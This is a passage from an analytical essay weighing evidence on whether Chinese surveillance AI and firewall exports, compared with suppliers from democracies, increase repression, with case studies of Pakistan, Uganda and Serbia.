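|---|---|---|
| From all suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI as other countries, partly because they are richer. China's customers were more often weak democracies and autocracies, but Chinese companies still accounted for only about a quarter of these countries' deals. Most of these countries' suppliers were in neither China nor the United States.

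To allow for differences in wealth, Beraja and colleagues adjusted for the size of each economy and compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, beyond any such gap in its other advanced exports. American sales did not follow this pattern. Neither Chinese aid nor American companies' refusals to sell explained China's pattern. Only three of the 23 American companies had published a ban, and China's pattern was already visible before the first ban in 2018.

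Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a purchase that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. The chance did not rise in the years before the unrest, and the researchers found no similar pattern in mature democracies or in purchases from the United States. Chinese arms sales did follow a similar pattern. The estimate for surveillance AI is only just statistically significant, but the timing fits the rival view well, since purchases seem to follow protests.

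The researchers then examined elections in 46 autocracies and weak democracies, using an index that covers harassment of the opposition, media bias and similar problems. Elections deteriorated more in countries that had bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues described the purchases and the decline as possible "joint outcomes" of a government's move towards more control, and did not call the decline an effect of the technology. That is much more cautious than the title of their shorter article.

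Elections deteriorated in autocracies and weak democracies that bought American surveillance AI during unrest, as they did in those that bought Chinese systems, although the American estimate was less precise. Mature democracies that bought from China showed no consistent decline. Surveillance technology of any origin might still do harm in the wrong hands, but these results give little reason to think Chinese equipment is especially harmful.

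One other figure seems to support the export claim. Of the 21 countries that bought more than the typical amount of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. With so few countries, a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

### What follows a Huawei contract

Carter and Carter, two political scientists at the University of Southern California, went further and tried to measure cause and effect. They used a database of 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. They measured outcomes using ratings by country experts at V-Dem, a research project on democracy based in Sweden. The ratings cover how often a government filters political content online, shuts down the internet, monitors social media and arrests people for what they post.

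Carter and Carter used a method called generalized synthetic control to estimate how each country would have developed without Huawei. They first used countries without a Huawei project to estimate how repression changed over time, including shared trends with unmeasured causes. They then used the years before each recipient's contract to estimate how closely that country had followed those trends, and projected it forward. If a country's projected score for filtering in 2014 was 0.5 and the experts gave it 0.9, the method would attribute the 0.4 difference to Huawei.

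In autocracies, all four kinds of repression rose after a Huawei project. The filtering score rose by between 0.28 and 0.48, depending on the minimum contract size counted. The average autocracy scored 0.94 and the average democracy −1.28, so the increase was between an eighth and a fifth of the gap between them. Arrests rose less, by about a tenth of the gap. The effects generally took a year or two to appear, which would fit the time needed to install equipment.

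Carter and Carter found "no clear or consistent" effect of Huawei projects in democracies, but their study can't rule out that the projects led to more social media monitoring there. The estimated rise in monitoring was between half and three-quarters of the rise in autocracies, and was too uncertain to distinguish reliably from zero. Shutdowns and arrests in democracies, if anything, went down.

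The method handles self-selection better than a simple comparison does, because it allows for lasting differences between countries and for trends they share. Carter and Carter also adjusted for protests, coups, elections and income. They found that neither other Chinese aid nor general growth in internet access had the same effect, which makes it less likely that the experts assumed the worst of any government close to Beijing.

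But the method can't detect when a government decides, in the same year, to buy the equipment and to start filtering the internet. The projection would wrongly attribute all the effects of that decision to Huawei. Beraja and colleagues' finding about unrest suggests that some governments buy face recognition in this way. Carter and Carter adjust for protests, which addresses part of the problem but doesn't account for a ruler's private plans.

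The two studies also disagree about who buys. Carter and Carter found that countries with large populations, low incomes and existing Chinese aid got more from Huawei, and that the type of government made no difference once they allowed for these factors. Greitens (2020) likewise found little correlation between a country's level of democracy and its adoption of Chinese surveillance technology. Beraja and colleagues found that sales leaned towards autocracies, but they counted deals by companies that sell face recognition, whereas about 90% of Huawei's projects by value were in communications, which can mean an ordinary phone network. The type of government may affect demand for face-recognition cameras but not for phone networks.

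The Huawei contracts are mostly secret, so Carter and Carter couldn't tell which ones included a censorship tool. That is a weakness if the aim is to find out whether a design embeds political values. They also didn't compare Huawei with Ericsson, Nokia or Cisco in similar countries. Their results are good evidence that Huawei projects help autocracies repress people online, but they don't show that another supplier's equipment would have helped less.

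Huawei's staff may have mattered as much as its equipment. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Carter and Carter cite, Huawei engineers helped Ugandan police use spyware in 2018 on the phone of Bobi Wine, a singer who had become the leading opponent of President Yoweri Museveni. Huawei employees reportedly did similar work in Zambia, whose president at the time had won an election. Huawei denied the allegations. The newspaper found nothing particular to Huawei's technology that had made the spying possible.

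China can also influence other governments by example. Venezuela introduced an identity card that records people's voting behaviour, party membership and medical history in a database run on servers from the Chinese company ZTE. "What we saw in China changed everything," a Venezuelan adviser said of the card. If so, Venezuela imported an idea from China as well as the servers. It could probably have run the same database on servers from another country.

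### Similar features under both kinds of government

Studies of trade don't look inside the systems being traded. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) examined six systems. Four are used by countries that democracy indexes class as democracies (the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Israel) and two by countries classed as autocracies (China and Russia). They followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state, and looked for features that help a government act in authoritarian ways. They expected these features to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies.

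| System | Where and for what | Features of concern | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States, reading licence plates | Links to national police databases; vague reasons logged for searches | In over 6,000 cities and growing |
| Face recognition vans | Britain, finding wanted people | Links to other databases; wide discretion for officers | Growing |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, detecting welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often in tests | The city scrapped it after bias audits |
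| Lavender | Israel, choosing targets in Gaza | 10% error rate; operators can defer to its choices | Reportedly no longer in use |
| IJOP | China, policing Xinjiang | Combines medical, travel and phone data; works with cameras that detect Uyghurs | Growing |
| Sfera | Moscow, paying metro fares by face | Links to passport and other public databases | Growing |

The features appeared in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations. The American, British, Russian and Chinese systems all pool data from many sources. Rules are also weak in several places. Britain has relied on a patchwork of guidance for police face recognition, while Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the security services.

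Some safeguards were weak in practice. American police must log a reason when they search Flock's data, but investigators found entries too vague to audit. The Israeli military said analysts checked Lavender's targets against international law, but according to investigative reports, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly confirming that it was male. Lavender is a weapon of war, so it is only marginally relevant to a comparison of how states treat their own people.

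Of these features, the ones that belong to the design are mainly the links between databases, the error rates and the categories into which a system sorts people. Many others, such as a gap in British law or an officer's careless log entry, depend on the people and institutions around the system, and a strict judge could change them without touching the software. Similar categories can have different origins. Engineers in Xinjiang deliberately built tools to identify Uyghurs, whereas Amsterdam's developers discovered in testing that their program treated foreigners unfairly.

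While Amsterdam published its test results and gave up the system, Moscow police had used Sfera to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests by 2022. Some former protesters also reported being arrested just before public holidays, when no new protest had begun. Bernard (2026) noted in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* that the Chinese and Russian systems in the findings stood out for controlling information and arresting people in advance, and the American and Israeli ones for safeguards that didn't work. Democracies' systems therefore seem to have dangerous features too, though some democracies are better at finding and removing them.

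Six cases are too few to show how common any of this is. Sania and colleagues chose systems with enough public documents in English, and left the study of features that restrain governments to later research. They also couldn't find out much about how most of the systems, including the American one, worked internally.

### Pakistan's firewall changes suppliers

Pakistan provides something close to the comparison that the trade studies lack, because its government bought the same kind of tool first from a company in a democracy and then from one in China. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) used trade records and a large leak of company documents to trace the country's national firewall. The first version, installed in 2018, used technology from Sandvine, a Canadian company whose equipment inspects and manages internet traffic. In 2023 Pakistan replaced it with technology from Geedge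 Networks, a company founded by Fang Binxing, who helped create China's Great Firewall.

The second version combined Chinese technology with parts from Niagara Networks in the United States and Thales in France. The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025) reported that Geedge had apparently reused Sandvine's installations. Sandvine, by then renamed AppLogic, replied that any such hardware was off-the-shelf, with nothing unique to its product.

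The new supplier, Geedge, did make the firewall better at tracking local traffic and at detecting and blocking tools for getting around censorship, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says* reported that the firewall can block about two million connections at a time. Dawn's *Pakistani authorities allegedly spying on millions through mass surveillance systems* reports that Pakistan has blocked the websites of the PTI, the opposition party of the jailed former prime minister Imran Khan, and Fact Focus, an investigative news outlet.

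Pakistan's heavier censorship after it installed the Chinese firewall may have had causes other than where the firewall came from. The army had broken with Khan in 2022, the year before Geedge arrived, and the authorities went on to detain thousands of PTI activists. The government therefore had a stronger reason to censor as well as a better tool. A newer Canadian product might also have blocked more than the 2018 version did.

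Pakistan's phone-tapping system is mostly German and Emirati. Phone companies there must install interception equipment of the general kind that mobile standards provide for. Germany's Utimaco supplied technology that sifts subscribers' data, and the UAE's Datafusion supplied the monitoring centre where officers read it. The army and the ISI, Pakistan's main spy agency, can use the system to follow at least four million phones at once. Pakistani law requires warrants, but Amnesty International found that the authorities often ignore them. A journalist who had written about corruption said that officials questioned anyone he called and that he now goes months without speaking to his family.

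The phone system also provides the clearest evidence in Pakistan that a design can change what a state is able to do. Under the same law, the same spies can read the pages someone visits on unencrypted sites but, as with Wikipedia, can learn only which site the person visited when the site is encrypted.

Sandvine's record elsewhere shows that a supplier from a democracy can do a lot of business with dictators. It supplied the governments of Egypt, Belarus and Russia, among others, according to Access Now's *Proceed with caution*. In February 2024 the US government barred American companies from supplying Sandvine without a licence because Egypt had used Sandvine's technology to block news and target political figures and human rights activists, as Bloomberg Law's *US Blacklists Sandvine for Censorship, Web Monitoring Abroad* (2024) reported.

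The government lifted the restriction that October. By then, Sandvine had left 32 non-democratic countries and was leaving 24 more, according to CNBC Africa's *US removes Sandvine from trade restriction list after corporate reforms*. InterSecLab, a research group that analysed the leaked Geedge documents, identified four foreign governments among Geedge's clients and a fifth it couldn't name. Sandvine's equipment has ordinary uses, such as managing congestion, so many of the 56 countries may never have censored anything with it. Even so, these counts make it hard to argue that the trade is mainly Chinese.

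The difference in political systems did matter, because journalists, campaigners and American sanctions pushed Sandvine out, and Geedge has faced no such pressure at home. But the pressure only changed who sold to Pakistan and didn't make Pakistanis any freer. In Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar, by contrast, The Globe and Mail reported that Geedge supplied capabilities the governments hadn't had before. Myanmar's generals had seized power two years before Geedge started work there, so the technology can't explain the coup, but it may well help them stay in power.

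### Cameras in Kampala and Belgrade

The capitals of Uganda and Serbia both have large networks of Huawei cameras, and both governments wanted to use them with face recognition. The two governments used the cameras very differently, at least for several years.

In 2019 Uganda's police promised that their $126 million system would reduce violent crime, while opposition leaders feared that officers would use it against demonstrators, according to the South China Morning Post's *Uganda spends US$126 million on surveillance system with facial recognition from Huawei*. In November 2020, two months before an election, security forces arrested opposition candidate Bobi Wine on his way to a rally and killed 54 people during the protests that followed, according to Human Rights Watch's *One Year Later, No Justice for Victims of Uganda’s Lethal Clampdown* (2021).

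Ugandan police confirmed that Huawei's cameras had helped them track down some of the more than 836 suspects they had arrested, according to an article collected by the AI Incident Database. No court oversaw the system. Privacy International's *Huawei infiltration in Uganda* describes police plans to connect it to tax, identity and immigration records. Uganda's constitution protects privacy, but Carter and Carter note that the government ignored existing law and passed new laws in 2010 and 2011 that gave it more power over private communications and online speech.

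The security forces would probably have attacked the protesters even without cameras. The cameras more likely affected what happened afterwards, when the police could still visit people who had got home safely.

Serbia's interior ministry put up thousands of Huawei cameras in Belgrade before it had the legal power to use them as it wished. Serbian law, modelled on the EU's data protection rules, requires a risk assessment before anyone introduces such an intrusive system. The data protection commissioner twice rejected the ministry's assessment, according to EDRi's *Serbia withdraws a proposed Biometric Surveillance Bill following national and international pressure*. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups, and Serbian campaigners had spent years documenting the cameras and raising money to oppose them.

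The ministry then tried to change the law but withdrew a first draft in September 2021 after a public backlash, and a second after public hearings, according to EDRi's *SERBIA*. When protesters suspected that police were using facial recognition on them, the commissioner inspected the ministry and found that it had not used the technology. An investigation by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL also found no use of it, but did find that plainclothes officers had filmed the protesters in a widespread operation of doubtful legality.

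Ugandans also had privacy rights on paper, but nobody outside the police could block the cameras before they went into use. Serbia had an official with that power, and the government had to get a new law through public hearings to overrule him. Journalists and campaigners made sure that people noticed. Carter and Carter found the same three protections in democracies that avoided an increase in digital repression after a Huawei project: active citizens' groups, working courts and a free press.

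A comparison of two countries can't isolate the effect of these protections. Serbia is much richer than Uganda, it hopes to join the EU, and its police have used far less violence against crowds. Serbia's protections may also be failing. In June 2026, The Geopost's *Serbia copies Russia and Iran to track dissidents* reported that the ministry had dropped biometrics from its latest draft law but installed face recognition software anyway. The claim rests mainly on one source in the ministry. The source named NeoFace Watch, the Japanese program that South Wales Police had used, and confirmed earlier signs that the ministry also had the Russian program FindFace.

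Other forms of surveillance have continued during the dispute over cameras. The SHARE Foundation's *Total surveillance law proposed in Serbia* links to the group's finding that spyware had targeted at least 14 people there since the start of 2026, including student activists and a member of parliament. If a rule stops one tool, a determined government can look for another, though using spyware against 14 people threatens far fewer than matching every face in a crowd.

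### What the buyers could have bought elsewhere

The firewalls pass the first of the four tests because they favour the censor by detecting and blocking ways around censorship. Camera networks that match crowds against a police list also pass. On the second test, the result for the same product varies by country. Uganda's police used the cameras against protesters, while Serbia's commissioner kept the face recognition off for years.

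The third test is the cost of removal, and suppliers have been easy to switch. Pakistan replaced a Canadian firewall with a Chinese one in about a year and apparently kept some of the old installations. Serbia's ministry reportedly went to Japanese and Russian suppliers for the kind of facial recognition software that critics had feared Huawei would provide. Cameras are expensive to replace, but a government that wanted to stop watching people could leave them up and turn off the facial recognition.

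The fourth test requires outcomes to differ when only the design differs. In Uganda and Serbia, the users and the laws differed most, and the results differed with them. Carter and Carter's study remains the best evidence that the technology itself adds to repression in autocracies, since those that received Huawei technology became more repressive than similar countries without it. The study supports a general claim that surveillance tools strengthen rulers who face few checks. A claim about Chinese values would need evidence that Chinese tools do this more than comparable tools from Canada, Germany or Japan, and none of these studies compares them.

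The function used in Xinjiang to label a face as Uyghur is the most likely to provide such evidence. A licence plate reader can find a stolen car, but software that sorts passers-by by ethnicity has few uses apart from singling people out. If it came as a standard part of an imported camera system, the police would have a tool for persecution that they might never have asked for. Researchers can't easily check whether this has happened, because Chinese suppliers often make buyers keep the details secret. Huawei's contract for a safe city in Mauritius, for example, required the police to cite confidentiality when civil society groups asked about it.
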